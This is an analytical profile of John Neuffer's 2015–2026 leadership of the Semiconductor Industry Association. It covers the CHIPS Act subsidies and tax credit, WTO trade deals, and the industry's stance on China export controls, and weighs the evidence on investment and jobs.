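# John Neuffer at the Semiconductor Industry Association, 2015–2026

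## Who John Neuffer is and what his job was

John Neuffer is a former American trade official who led the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip industry's main lobby group, as president and chief executive from January 2015 to the end of September 2026. The industry faced three main disputes in those years. The first was over whether the US government should pay companies to build fabs, the factories that make chips, in the US. The second concerned China, which was the industry's largest single market but whose government was trying to replace American chips with Chinese ones. The third was over export controls on AI chips, which are rules that ban companies from exporting the processors used to train and run AI models, or require them to get a government licence first.

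### From Tokyo to Washington

Neuffer grew up in Montana and Washington State. Early in his career, he lived in Japan for 11 years, nine of them as a political analyst at the Mitsui Kaijyo Research Institute. He wrote a widely read newsletter on Japanese politics and regular commentary for the Asian Wall Street Journal and Newsweek Japan, among others, and he speaks Japanese. The fullest account of that period is *John Neuffer*, a profile from the United States Information Technology Office (USITO), which represents American technology companies in Beijing.

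When Keizo Obuchi became Japan's prime minister in July 1998, Neuffer, then an analyst, suggested that he was about as exciting as cold pizza. CBS News was still repeating the remark when Obuchi fell ill in office. In an interview with TIME, *I'm doing what needs to be done*, Obuchi named Neuffer as the analyst and said that Neuffer had since come to see him and withdrawn the comparison.

Neuffer then spent more than seven years at the Office of the US Trade Representative, the agency that negotiates trade agreements for the president. He was deputy assistant trade representative for Japan for over five years, then held the same rank for Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies, for the last two. He next joined the Information Technology Industry Council, a Washington association of technology companies, as senior vice president for global policy. He chaired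 the board's executive committee at USITO in 2011 and 2012 and kept a seat on it after he moved to SIA, so he had an ongoing connection to the China market well before it became a political problem.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) announced John Neuffer's appointment as president and CEO in December 2014. He replaced Brian Toohey, president since 2010, who was leaving for a research company in New Hampshire. In SIA's *John Neuffer Named President & CEO of SIA* (2014), Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive and SIA's chairman, attributed the choice to Neuffer's experience in trade and in the technology industry. When SIA announced Neuffer's retirement eleven years later, it listed a package of factory subsidies first among his achievements.

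### Whom the association speaks for

Five microelectronics pioneers founded SIA in 1977 to give the American industry a common voice on trade and technology. In 2014 it said that its members accounted for 80% of American chip production. By November 2019 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2019) claimed about 95% of US chip sales, and by 2026 it claimed 99% of the US industry by revenue, plus nearly two-thirds of chip firms from other countries. The measure changed from production to sales to revenue, so these figures don't reliably track growth, but they do leave very few American chip companies outside the association.

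Those companies govern SIA through a board made up mostly of chief executives. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Board of Directors* lists twenty company representatives for 2025, plus Neuffer. A few companies sent other executives, such as Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and Broadcom's chief legal officer. The chair changes almost every year, and the vice chair tends to move up. When SIA announced Rich Templeton of Texas Instruments as chair in late 2023, David Goeckeler, then at Western Digital, became vice chair. Goeckeler was chair in 2025, with Lisa Su of AMD as vice chair, and Su became chair that November (*Dr. Lisa Su, AMD Chair and CEO, Elected Chair*, 2025). Neuffer stayed through these changes, which probably gave him more influence than his formal position would suggest.

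Members also fund SIA. It reported revenue of $5.9 million for 2015 and $16 million for 2024, according to the tax filings that ProPublica, a news organisation, collects under *Semiconductor Industry Association*. About 95% of the 2024 revenue came from "program services", which for a trade association presumably means mostly members' dues. Neuffer's pay, before benefits, rose from about $556,000 to $1.28 million over the same period. It peaked at $1.49 million in 2022, the year Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which funds chip factories and chip research.

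The lobbying budget is a fairly small part of this. US law obliges organisations that lobby to report their spending each quarter:

| Period | SIA's reported lobbying spending |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | $370,000 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $400,000 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $500,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $450,000 |

At the 2025 pace, SIA would spend about $2 million on lobbying in a full year, roughly an eighth of its 2024 revenue. Before Neuffer, it spent $840,000 over the two-year 2012 election cycle, or around $105,000 a quarter, according to Influence Explorer's *Semiconductor Industry Assn*, an entry in a database of money in US politics. Spending therefore roughly quadrupled. Members can also lobby on their own, and SIA's reports don't include that spending.

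### One position for companies that want different things

SIA's members make money in different ways. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them. Intel, GlobalFoundries and Texas Instruments own chip factories. Micron and Sandisk sell memory chips, which store data.

A subsidy for new fabs goes directly to the companies that build them and helps chip designers only indirectly, by giving them an American plant to order from. A ban on selling AI chips to China immediately reduces Nvidia's and AMD's revenue but matters much less to a company whose chips go into cars or factory equipment. Both policies affect Micron, which builds fabs and also sells memory for the servers that house AI chips.

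Part of Neuffer's job was to combine the member companies' priorities into a single programme. USITO says he worked with member companies and the board "to align industry priorities and policy goals". Judging by what SIA asked for, it usually did this by including something for everyone. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, it lobbied under one heading on tax incentives for manufacturing, research and chip design. The head of such a body therefore presents outsiders with a position the members could accept, which may or may not be what he would have argued on his own. That position tends to be vaguest where the members disagree most.

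Open disagreement is rare, but one apparent case surfaced in November 2026, after Neuffer had left. The industry had opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make companies build tracking into the AI chips they export. Yet Nvidia had privately assured Bill Foster, the member of Congress behind the bill, that such tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

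SIA's public statements differ in how far they can be attributed to Neuffer. The press release quotations under his name are his in the ordinary sense, even if he was speaking for the board. SIA's submissions to government agencies are institutional documents. The written testimony on competition with China that the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) gave a House subcommittee is somewhere in between, because Neuffer's biography is attached but the text is written throughout in SIA's name ("SIA strongly believes"). Colleagues gave other testimony. In 2025 David Isaacs, SIA's vice president for government affairs, argued before the Senate Finance Committee for wider foreign markets and a larger tax credit for fabs, as the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Advocates for U.S. Trade Policies that Advance American Leadership in Semiconductors* recounts. As head of the organisation,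 Neuffer was still responsible for that testimony.

Isaacs signed SIA's lobbying reports. For the first quarter of 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) named him, Molly O'Leary and Zachary Isakowitz as its lobbyists. A year later, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) named Isaacs, O'Leary and James Redstone, a former staff member of the House Appropriations Committee. Neuffer is on neither list, but he may still have dealt with officials, because the law requires the names only of people who spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. The 2026 report covers eight bills on chip security and related matters, including the Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chip companies serve American buyers before they export. Neither report shows which side SIA took, because the form requires only the subject.

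### Two kinds of market share

Many of Neuffer's arguments rely on two numbers that are easy to confuse. A country's share of sales is the percentage of world chip revenue earned by companies based there, wherever their chips are made. Its share of capacity is the percentage of the world's chip manufacturing capacity located there, whoever owns it. In 2025 SIA put the American share of sales at 50.7%. It estimated that the American share of capacity was about 12% in 2020.

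Both can be true because so many American companies design chips and leave the manufacturing to others. When Nvidia sells a processor that a Taiwanese company made in Taiwan, the revenue counts towards the American share of sales and the fab towards Taiwan's share of capacity. American companies already had close to half of world sales when SIA testified in 2018, so that share has barely moved. The American share of capacity had been falling or flat for decades, but SIA's *Winning the Chip Race* (2025) projected that it would rise for the first time in forty years.

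SIA could therefore describe the United States as both leading the industry and falling behind, without contradicting itself. It used the low US share of capacity to argue for subsidies and the high share of sales to argue against restricting exports, since roughly 70% of the industry's 2024 revenue came from customers outside the United States. "Market share" in a quotation could mean either figure, so it helps to check which is meant. The 2018 testimony also includes a third figure: nearly half of the manufacturing operations of major US chip firms were in the United States. This figure counts only American firms' operations, so it isn't the US share of world capacity, which would also include fabs owned by Taiwanese, Korean and Chinese companies.

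### Tariffs on chips and on data

Neuffer came from the trade field. When the Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) announced his retirement, it credited his tenure with two trade agreements.

One was the expansion of the Information Technology Agreement. Under this 1996 agreement, a group of World Trade Organization (WTO) members abolished tariffs on a list of technology products. In December 2015 they added 201 more, including newer types of chip. This was valuable to the chip industry, which ships its products across several borders before anyone buys them. Neuffer's contribution is harder to judge. Negotiations had started in 2012, when he was still at the Information Technology Industry Council, and he had been at SIA for less than a year when they finished. Toohey did say in 2014 that he and Neuffer had worked closely on "key international initiatives", but he didn't say which.

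The other was, in SIA's words, "a global deal to prevent governments from charging tariffs on cross-border data transfers". Chip companies care about the deal because their design files move constantly between engineers, manufacturers and customers in different countries. It was older and weaker than SIA's description suggests. WTO members first agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and had renewed that promise ever since, usually for two years at a time. The last renewal, in March 2024, ran until the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*. SIA listed the deal among Neuffer's successes on 28 January 2026, about two months before it was due to expire.

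Ministers met in Yaoundé, the capital of Cameroon, in March and could not agree to extend the temporary ban, so it lapsed. In April SIA reported that negotiators had failed to make the ban permanent, which understated the setback.

The damage so far looks limited. The lapse does not itself create any duties, because each government can still choose not to charge them, as Channels TV (2026) pointed out. According to the Third World Network, a group of members that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Singapore has promised to keep electronic transmissions duty-free among themselves from 8 May 2026 and has invited others to join. Chip companies no longer have that assurance from members outside the group.

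The WTO had not restored the ban on data duties by the time Neuffer left. Its General Council met days later, on 5 and 6 October 2026, and took no decision on the ban, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Some members are also blocking recognition of a separate agreement on electronic commerce, which has 67 participants, as a WTO agreement, and at the same meeting the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as its depositary, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). Of the two trade agreements in the retirement notice, the tariff cuts on chips still stand, while the ban on data duties is now a promise among some of the countries it used to bind.

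### The handover

SIA announced in January that Neuffer would retire in mid-2026, once the board had found a successor with the help of the recruitment firm Korn Ferry. In August, SIA named Michael Robbins as his successor, starting on 1 October, and Neuffer stayed on through September (I-Connect007, 2026).

Robbins came from the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, which represents makers of drones and other autonomous machines in the commercial and defence markets, and he is an officer in the US Navy Reserve. Earlier he ran government affairs for the airline pilots' union and spent ten years working for John Dingell, a long-serving congressman from Michigan, rising to chief of staff. In 2014 the board had picked someone who knew trade ministries, but this time it chose someone who knew Congress and the defence business, where most of the fights over AI chips now take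 place.

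## Public money for American chip factories

Neuffer argued for the CHIPS Act most fully in an op-ed for The Hill, *Pass the CHIPS Act to seize America's big semiconductor opportunity* (2022), which appeared on 26 July, a day before the Senate passed the bill. His case has four steps:

1. The US share of capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12%.
2. A fab costs 25–50% more to build and run in the US than overseas.
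3. Most of that difference exists because other governments subsidise fabs and Washington did not.
4. If Washington paid too, companies would put more of their new fabs in the US.

He also argued for haste because chip companies were in the middle of a building boom and were then picking sites. The issue, he said, was "not whether chip companies will invest, but rather where". The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, had put the cost at $79 billion over ten years. In return, Neuffer promised hundreds of thousands of jobs and hundreds of billions of dollars in company investment.

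The American share may have fallen because the rest of the world built fabs faster, rather than because American fabs shut. The third step is weaker. The cost figures match those in a September 2020 study by SIA and the Boston Consulting Group, *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which attributed 40–70% of the gap to government incentives. At 40%, subsidies explain less than half of the gap. The rest comes from things like labour and construction costs, which a subsidy can offset but not remove. If those costs keep American fabs more expensive, the next round of fabs will need public money as well.

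### How the request grew

In 2018 SIA asked for research money and skilled workers, but not for factory grants. A proposal for factory money reached Congress in June 2020, when Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the first CHIPS bill. It offered a 40% tax credit for chipmaking equipment, $10 billion to match state incentives for factories and $12 billion for research, according to the South China Morning Post.

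The SIA published its study three months later, making the case for a bigger programme. The study compared the cost of building a fab and running it for ten years in different countries, then estimated how many fabs companies would build in the US over the next decade at each level of subsidy: nine with no new federal programme, 14 with $20 billion and 19 with $50 billion. By those estimates, the first $20 billion would add five fabs at $4 billion of subsidy each, and the next $30 billion would add five more at $6 billion each.

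Congress chose the larger figure. The Senate passed a precursor bill in June 2021 by 68 votes to 32, and President Biden signed the CHIPS Act on 9 August 2022. *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) breaks down the Act's $52.7 billion into $39 billion in incentives for factories, $13 billion for research through the Commerce and Defense departments, and small sums for training and work with allies. Commerce could also lend or guarantee up to $75 billion.

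Companies could also claim the chip investment tax credit, worth 25% of what they invested in a factory for chips or chipmaking equipment. Neuffer had asked for it to cover chip design too, in a letter to the Columbus Dispatch that July. Congress left design out, so the SIA members that own no fabs can't claim the credit for their main work. Neuffer asked again for design to be covered in *Two Years After CHIPS Enactment* (2024), an article for SIA. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, backed the same change in *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025).

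### What the credit pays on one fab

A company that builds a qualifying factory can claim the percentage as a tax credit, or take the money as a refund if it owes no tax, as Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* explains. It doesn't have to compete for the credit the way it would for a grant.

Suppose an American fab costs $10 billion, all of it qualifying spending. If that is 25% more than the same fab would cost abroad, the foreign fab costs $8 billion and the gap is $2 billion. If it is 50% more, the foreign fab costs about $6.7 billion and the gap is about $3.3 billion.

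| | 25% credit | 35% credit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit on a $10 billion fab | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Cost left to the company | $7.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Part of a $2 billion gap covered | all | all |
| Part of a $3.3 billion gap covered | three-quarters | all |

This calculation overstates how much of the cost gap the credit closes, because SIA's gap includes running costs and the credit applies only to investment. Still, a 35% credit is large relative to the disadvantage it is meant to offset, and a company can also receive a grant.

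The higher rate came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax law of July 2025. It applies to property that companies bring into service after 31 December 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Bipartisan Push for Semiconductor Credit Extension, Expansion*. A company that broke ground in 2023 expecting 25% and opened its $10 billion fab in 2026 so gained an extra $1 billion for a decision it had already made. Congress kept the requirement that construction start by 31 December 2026, so a company that breaks ground in January 2027 gets no credit. If the aim was to attract new fabs, a later deadline would have done more than a higher rate.

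### Would the companies have built anyway?

House Ways and Means Republicans (2022), then led by Kevin Brady of Texas, opposed the CHIPS Act by listing $69 billion of chip factories that companies had announced before it became law. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was spending $12 billion in Arizona. Intel was spending $20 billion there and another $20 billion in Ohio, and Samsung was spending $17 billion in Texas. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quoted the Wall Street Journal's observation that TSMC had tripled its capital spending between 2019 and 2022 without American subsidies.

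The usual reply is that companies expected the subsidies. Erten and colleagues found that chip employment started to rise around the Senate vote of June 2021, more than a year before the signing. This explanation fits Samsung's fab and Intel's in Ohio, which both came after that vote, but it fits TSMC's first Arizona fab poorly. TSMC announced that fab in May 2020 (Wu and Liu, *Where the CHIPS Fall*, Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, 2026), the month before Cornyn and Warner introduced their bill. Federal officials were already negotiating with chipmakers by then, so TSMC may have expected some kind of help.

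Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, an economist who commented on the paper by Erten and colleagues, gave an account that seems closer to the truth. The global chip shortage meant companies had to add capacity somewhere, and the promise of subsidies may have brought it to the US. This is Neuffer's "where" argument, but it doesn't justify all of the spending. In SIA's own 2020 model, nine of the 19 fabs under a $50 billion programme would have come without it, and a government that can't tell which nine will subsidise those too.

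### Other governments pay as well

If every government subsidises fabs, companies may build roughly where they would have built without subsidies, with taxpayers covering part of the bill. There are signs that governments are competing in this way. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, classifies the European Union's Chips Act, which followed the American law within thirteen months, as a defensive response to it. It classifies Japan's support for the chipmaker Rapidus and the third round of China's state chip fund the same way.

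Neuffer answered that the race had already begun. He wrote that by July 2022, China, South Korea, Japan and the EU had announced hundreds of billions of dollars for chips. Those announcements came before the American law, so the United States was joining a race more than starting one, although some of the announcements may have been responses to the bills that preceded the law.

The weakness of this answer is that it can always justify more subsidies, because each government's programme becomes a reason for another's. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, used it again in November 2026 when he pointed out that China's third fund, at about $47.5 billion, is larger than the CHIPS Act's entire $39 billion for factories. Neuffer doesn't suggest in his op-ed where the US should stop.

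### Paying profitable companies

In *What to Expect From Washington's Latest Industrial Policy*, the economist Veronique de Rugy (2022) argued that the bill was corporate welfare in response to a temporary shortage. One reply, which follows from Neuffer's argument, is that even a profitable company builds where it is cheapest, so the subsidy pays for the location whether or not the company needs the cash. This is a fair defence of a grant that depends on building in the US, but it does little to justify the extra ten percentage points for fabs already under construction.

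Critics also proposed other uses for the money. For about the same cost, House Republicans would have doubled the research tax credit and let all companies deduct investment immediately. Carrillo Obregon (2022), in *CHIPS, a path toward inefficiency, waste and political dysfunction*, preferred faster deductions and trade agreements to what he saw as wasteful subsidies. These measures would have benefited many more industries. But Neuffer wanted companies to build fabs in the United States, and a bigger research credit doesn't pay them to choose Arizona over Taiwan.

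The AI boom has made the objection stronger. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, Michel (2026) argues that Congress should let the credit expire because it subsidises data centres and the AI buildout. The credit also has no cap, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, so its cost rises with every new project. In 2022, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the credit would cost about $24 billion. Wu and Liu estimate that the first TSMC and Intel projects in Arizona alone would receive $11.2 billion. If half of the $825 billion that companies have announced across the country qualified at 35%, the credit would cost about $144 billion, six times the original estimate.

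One answer to the complaint is to give taxpayers a share of the profits. The Trump administration did this with Intel, taking a stake of about 10% in exchange for the company's CHIPS money. Erten and colleagues note that it did not ask the same of other recipients. They suggest that loans with warrants, which are options to buy shares later at a set price, may work better than owning part of a company outright.

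### Announcements and working fabs

Neuffer usually measured the law's success by announcements. In August 2024 he counted more than 80 projects in 25 states, worth nearly $450 billion. By November 2026 the total was above 160 projects in 30 states and $825 billion, according to Park (2026), *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, on the Korean news site iNews24.

Neuffer's total started from 2020, when the bill first came before Congress, so it includes projects that opponents cited as proof that the law was unnecessary. The later growth may also be due to soaring demand for AI chips and to the Trump administration's threats of chip tariffs, which it has used to push companies to build in the US. The $825 billion is what companies plan to spend, and the law is responsible for only some unknown part of it.

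Maricopa County in Arizona, which includes Phoenix, is the best place to compare plans with results. TSMC and Intel have committed about $300 billion there, more than a third of the national total. Wu and Liu found that less than a quarter of that investment had materialised by the end of 2025, with two of six planned fabs in production. The House Republicans' list had both companies' first Arizona projects finished by early 2024. TSMC reached large-volume production in the last quarter of 2024 and Intel a year later. Some delay between finishing a fab and running it at volume is normal, but a delay of nearly two years is not.

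The government was slow as well. Commerce finalised its first major awards in November 2024, more than two years after Biden signed the law. Cornyn (2026), who helped to write the law, still defends it in *CHIPS Act will help America win the AI race with China*, but he criticises the Biden administration for loading it with unrelated social goals and says permits held up projects. Chodorow-Reich, who has no such stake in the law, also thinks that requirements such as worksite childcare probably added to the delays. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* adds that customer demand appears to have shaped some companies' timetables.

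In 2024, Neuffer cited another study by SIA and the Boston Consulting Group in writing that the US would attract 28% of the world's chip investment between 2024 and 2032, compared with 9% without the CHIPS Act. Anyone can check the 28% figure in 2032, but the 9% figure will always depend on the model behind it because the law did pass.

### Jobs

SIA forecast in May 2021 that federal incentives would create 42,000 jobs in the chip industry, and in a 2024 article Neuffer expected 56,000 direct jobs from the announced projects. Erten and colleagues estimate that the law had created 15,000–16,000 chip industry jobs by 2024, plus 15,000–30,000 in related work such as construction. They compared counties that already had chip plants with high-tech counties that had none, and also compared counties with fabs with counties that had other kinds of chip facility.

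Even that estimate may be too high. Chodorow-Reich pointed out that the comparison counties had fewer than 3,000 chip workers between them, so the method mostly measures growth in the counties with chip plants. Most of that growth came before the signing, during the global shortage. On one reading of the data, chip employment in Germany rose at about the same time without any CHIPS Act. Pinelopi Goldberg, the paper's other discussant, noted that the national gain had almost vanished by February 2025, as Intel laid off workers. But most of the new fabs hadn't opened yet, so these figures can't show how many people will eventually work in them.

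The Arizona results are similar. Wu and Liu compared Maricopa County with a weighted mix of similar counties and found no net gain in chip manufacturing jobs. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people, but Intel was cutting staff nearby. Other industries had gained about 26,500 jobs by 2025, more than half of them in construction and therefore mostly temporary. Wu and Liu put the federal cost at about $550,000 per job in grants, or close to $1 million with the tax credit. Earlier studies of fiscal stimulus found costs of $22,000–$125,000 per job.

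Those costs per job are probably too high. Wu and Liu expect them to fall as more fabs open. They also count $14.5 billion in grants, which equals the entire TSMC and Intel awards combined, and Intel's covers Oregon and Ohio as well as Arizona.

Wu and Liu, like Goldberg, stress that jobs were never the law's main purpose. Goldberg would judge the law by whether the new fabs are making chips, how advanced those chips are and what they cost. By that standard it has had some success, because TSMC's Arizona plant has produced wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. But Neuffer promoted the bill partly on jobs, and the job gains documented so far are well below what he promised.

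### The December deadline

Commerce was due to receive its last CHIPS money for factories in the 2026 fiscal year, so the tax credit is now the main subsidy left for new projects. In November 2025, Representatives Brian Fitzpatrick and Brendan Boyle introduced a bill to extend the credit through 2031 and open it to suppliers of materials. SEMI (2025), the trade association for the wider chip supply chain, supported the bill. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, endorsed an extension in August 2026.

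On 19 November, Cornyn and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced S.5809, which would extend the credit by five years. Samsung and TSMC have their big American sites in the two senators' states. The bill went to the Finance Committee, and on 21 November SIA, by then under Robbins, urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year. Gelsinger asked for one year more than the bill offers. He argued that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the US while the credit makes the investment affordable, so neither can replace the other. There was no sign of a vote on the bill by 5 December.

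Companies that can start construction before the cut-off don't need it. On 4 December, 27 days before the cut-off, Trump attended the groundbreaking for TSMC's latest expansion in Arizona. PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026) had previewed the trip, and the White House's *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) presented the event as a triumph for American technology.

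## Selling chips to China

In 2017, about a third of the world's chip sales were in China. American companies made a little over half of those sales, or $66.4 billion, a larger share than they had in any other region. The Semiconductor Industry Association gave these figures in its House testimony of September 2018, which is the fullest statement of Neuffer's position on China.

In that testimony SIA complained that Chinese officials pressed foreign companies to hand over technology in return for access to the market, and that a few state-owned institutions stole it. It estimated that the Chinese authorities had earmarked $90–100 billion for the country's chipmakers. The authorities aimed to raise Chinese companies' share of the home market from under 20% to at least 70% by 2025. But SIA also insisted that American companies had to keep selling in China.

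These two positions are compatible, because sales in a rival's market can still pay for research at home. But China was planning to replace its American suppliers. If it succeeded, most of those sales would disappear whatever Washington did, so they could fund research only temporarily.

SIA's answer was to pressure China together with allies. It pointed out that the United States, Europe and Japan had made China back down over a compulsory wireless security standard in 2004, and over a 2009 rule that every computer sold there must carry state-approved filtering software. But China could drop those rules with little loss, whereas its chip programme was a national priority that it was less likely to give up.

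### Tariffs on American chips

In 2018 the Trump administration was putting tariffs on Chinese goods to punish forced technology transfer and theft. SIA shared the complaint but argued that tariffs on chips would hurt American companies. Chinese chipmakers sold almost nothing in the United States. American companies had designed or made most of the chips that arrived from China, and had sent them there for assembly, testing and packaging, which add only about 10% of a chip's value.

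Suppose an American company imports a $100 chip that was packaged in China, and the packaging accounts for $10 of the price. A 25% tariff on the full price would be $25, more than the Chinese plant earned for the work. The company would have to pay that tariff until it moved the packaging to another country.

In June 2019 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2019) made the same objection to tariffs on the wider technology industry, calling them "an ill-equipped tool" against theft. This broader objection is less convincing, partly because of a study that SIA itself commissioned from the Boston Consulting Group and released in March 2020, *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*. In it, Varas and Varadarajan expected device makers to move some assembly out of China to avoid tariffs. They thought this would cost American chip companies very little, because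 the device makers would keep buying the same chips.

### From Huawei to the whole country

SIA wanted officials to base export controls only on national security and foreign policy, and to review them regularly so that they didn't cover chips that had become ordinary. It also wanted the main chip-producing countries to adopt controls together. If the United States alone bans exports of a chip that a Korean company also makes, the American company loses the sale and China still gets the chip from the Korean company.

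In May 2019 the Commerce Department moved to put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. Neuffer didn't oppose the listing, but in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Escalation of U.S.-China Trade and Technology Tensions* (2019), he asked the administration to consult the industry and avoid harming American competitiveness. Two weeks later he complained that each "volley" in the trade dispute made chip companies "wince", according to the association.

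After that he mostly worked on the exceptions. In June he announced that companies could still legally sell some products to Huawei, as Semiconductor Digest reported. In August he asked for faster licence approvals, particularly for products that foreign rivals could easily replace, according to EMSNow's *SIA Statement Following Commerce’s Announcement to Extend the Temporary General License*. Commerce started approving some licences in November.

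In February 2020 President Trump tweeted that he wanted American companies to sell to China and that some of the proposed restrictions were "ridiculous". Neuffer applauded him, according to China Daily's *Trump voices opposition to proposed export controls* (2020). That month Neuffer said that American chip workers were already losing their jobs because of "walling off our largest market" (Swanson, *Trump effort to keep US tech out of China alarms American firms*, 2020).

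The relief ended in August 2020, when Commerce widened the Huawei rules to cover many more commercial chips. Neuffer said he was "surprised and concerned". His reply, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes* (2020), sums up his argument that sales of non-sensitive chips to China pay for US research, which is critical to the economy and to national security.

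American chip companies spend a little under a fifth of their revenue on research, so each $1 billion of lost sales would cut research spending by nearly $200 million. Varas and Varadarajan estimate that the Pentagon accounts for only about 1% of the industry's revenue, so it can't easily make up the difference. It relies on technology that commercial customers pay for. The argument depends heavily on which chips count as "non-sensitive", though, and the government's view of that was about to change.

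In October 2022 the Biden administration moved from restricting named companies to restricting China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, wanted to limit China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses, according to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) responded mildly at first. Its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022) accepted the security goal and asked officials to apply the rules "in a targeted way" and with allies.

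The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) took a firmer position in July 2023, when the administration was preparing to tighten the rules. Its *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) called on officials to "refrain from further restrictions" until they had consulted the industry more fully and assessed whether the controls were narrow, clear and coordinated with allies. SIA added that losing the Chinese market could undermine the CHIPS Act, and that more restrictions would bring more retaliation. China had already barred Micron's products from critical infrastructure that year.

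BIS went ahead with the new controls that October. SIA replied in its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023) that "overly broad, unilateral controls" encouraged foreign customers to look elsewhere. In December 2024 BIS added restrictions on advanced memory and put 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). SIA had been much less reluctant about controls on Russia. In February 2022 Neuffer said the industry was "fully committed" to complying with those that followed the invasion of Ukraine, according to SIA. Allies had joined those controls, and Russia was a far smaller market.

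### The case for the controls

Neuffer's argument covers only how fast the United States advances, but the American lead also depends on how fast China does. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made this the basis of policy in September 2022, when he said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". On that view, a sale that funds American research can still be a bad one if the chip helps China more.

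In a speech in December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo explained the military reasoning: "If we can deny them the chips they can't run the models". China then could not use the models to strengthen its military, she said (Robertson, 2023, *Commerce Dept needs funding to match China challenge, Raimondo says*). She told the chip executives in the audience who had been "a little cranky" about lost revenue that "such is life" and that national security "matters more than short-term revenue" (Fortune, 2023). This doesn't quite answer Neuffer, who worried about how the lost revenue would affect research over many years.

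Republicans in Congress were blunter. When the heads of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia came to Washington in July 2023 to lobby against tighter rules, Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, said he was "alarmed that some American CEOs continue to advocate for weaker export controls". Senator Marco Rubio accused the three companies of "putting profits ahead of national security", as National Review reported. China provided more than 60% of Qualcomm's revenue, about a quarter of Intel's and about a fifth of Nvidia's (Leonard and King, 2023, *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China*). But neither politician addressed the claim about research, which could be correct even if the companies stood to profit from it.

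The most detailed case came from Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the White House and the State Department before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee, concentrated on the machines that make chips. Five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan hold 80–85% of the market for them. A Chinese fab that used only Chinese machines probably could not make chips better than those first sold in 2004. Neuffer's objection that China can buy elsewhere is therefore weak when applied to these machines, provided that the Dutch and the Japanese cooperate.

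They have only partly cooperated. McGuire cited a congressional investigation of Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Between 2022 and 2024, the two companies more than tripled their sales to Chinese organisations that American toolmakers could not supply, an outcome Neuffer had warned of since 2018.

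Neuffer's association wanted Washington to hold back until its controls were "fully coordinated with allies". McGuire wants Washington to apply its own rules to Dutch and Japanese machines, which contain American technology, and to exempt each country once it adopts matching controls. SIA's approach gives allies little reason to hurry, since their companies gain from delay, while McGuire's would probably cause a serious quarrel with governments whose help the United States needs. In 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees took a middle course and urged the administration to press allies for countrywide controls on the machines that China can't make itself, according to India Weekly.

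### Did lost sales weaken American companies?

The 2020 study quantified Neuffer's argument. Varas and Varadarajan assumed that American companies would lose all their revenue from Chinese companies on the Entity List, and that other Chinese customers would replace at least half of their American chips wherever a well-established foreign supplier existed. They estimated the effect over three to five years under the restrictions then in place and under a complete ban on sales to China.

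LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, gives SIA's figures for what actually happened:

| | 2018 | Forecast, existing restrictions | Forecast, complete ban | Actual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share of sales | 48% | 40% | 30% | 53.4% |
| US chip sales | $226 billion | $190 billion | $143 billion | $425 billion |
| US companies' research spending | $40 billion | $30–35 billion | $16–28 billion | $76.8 billion |

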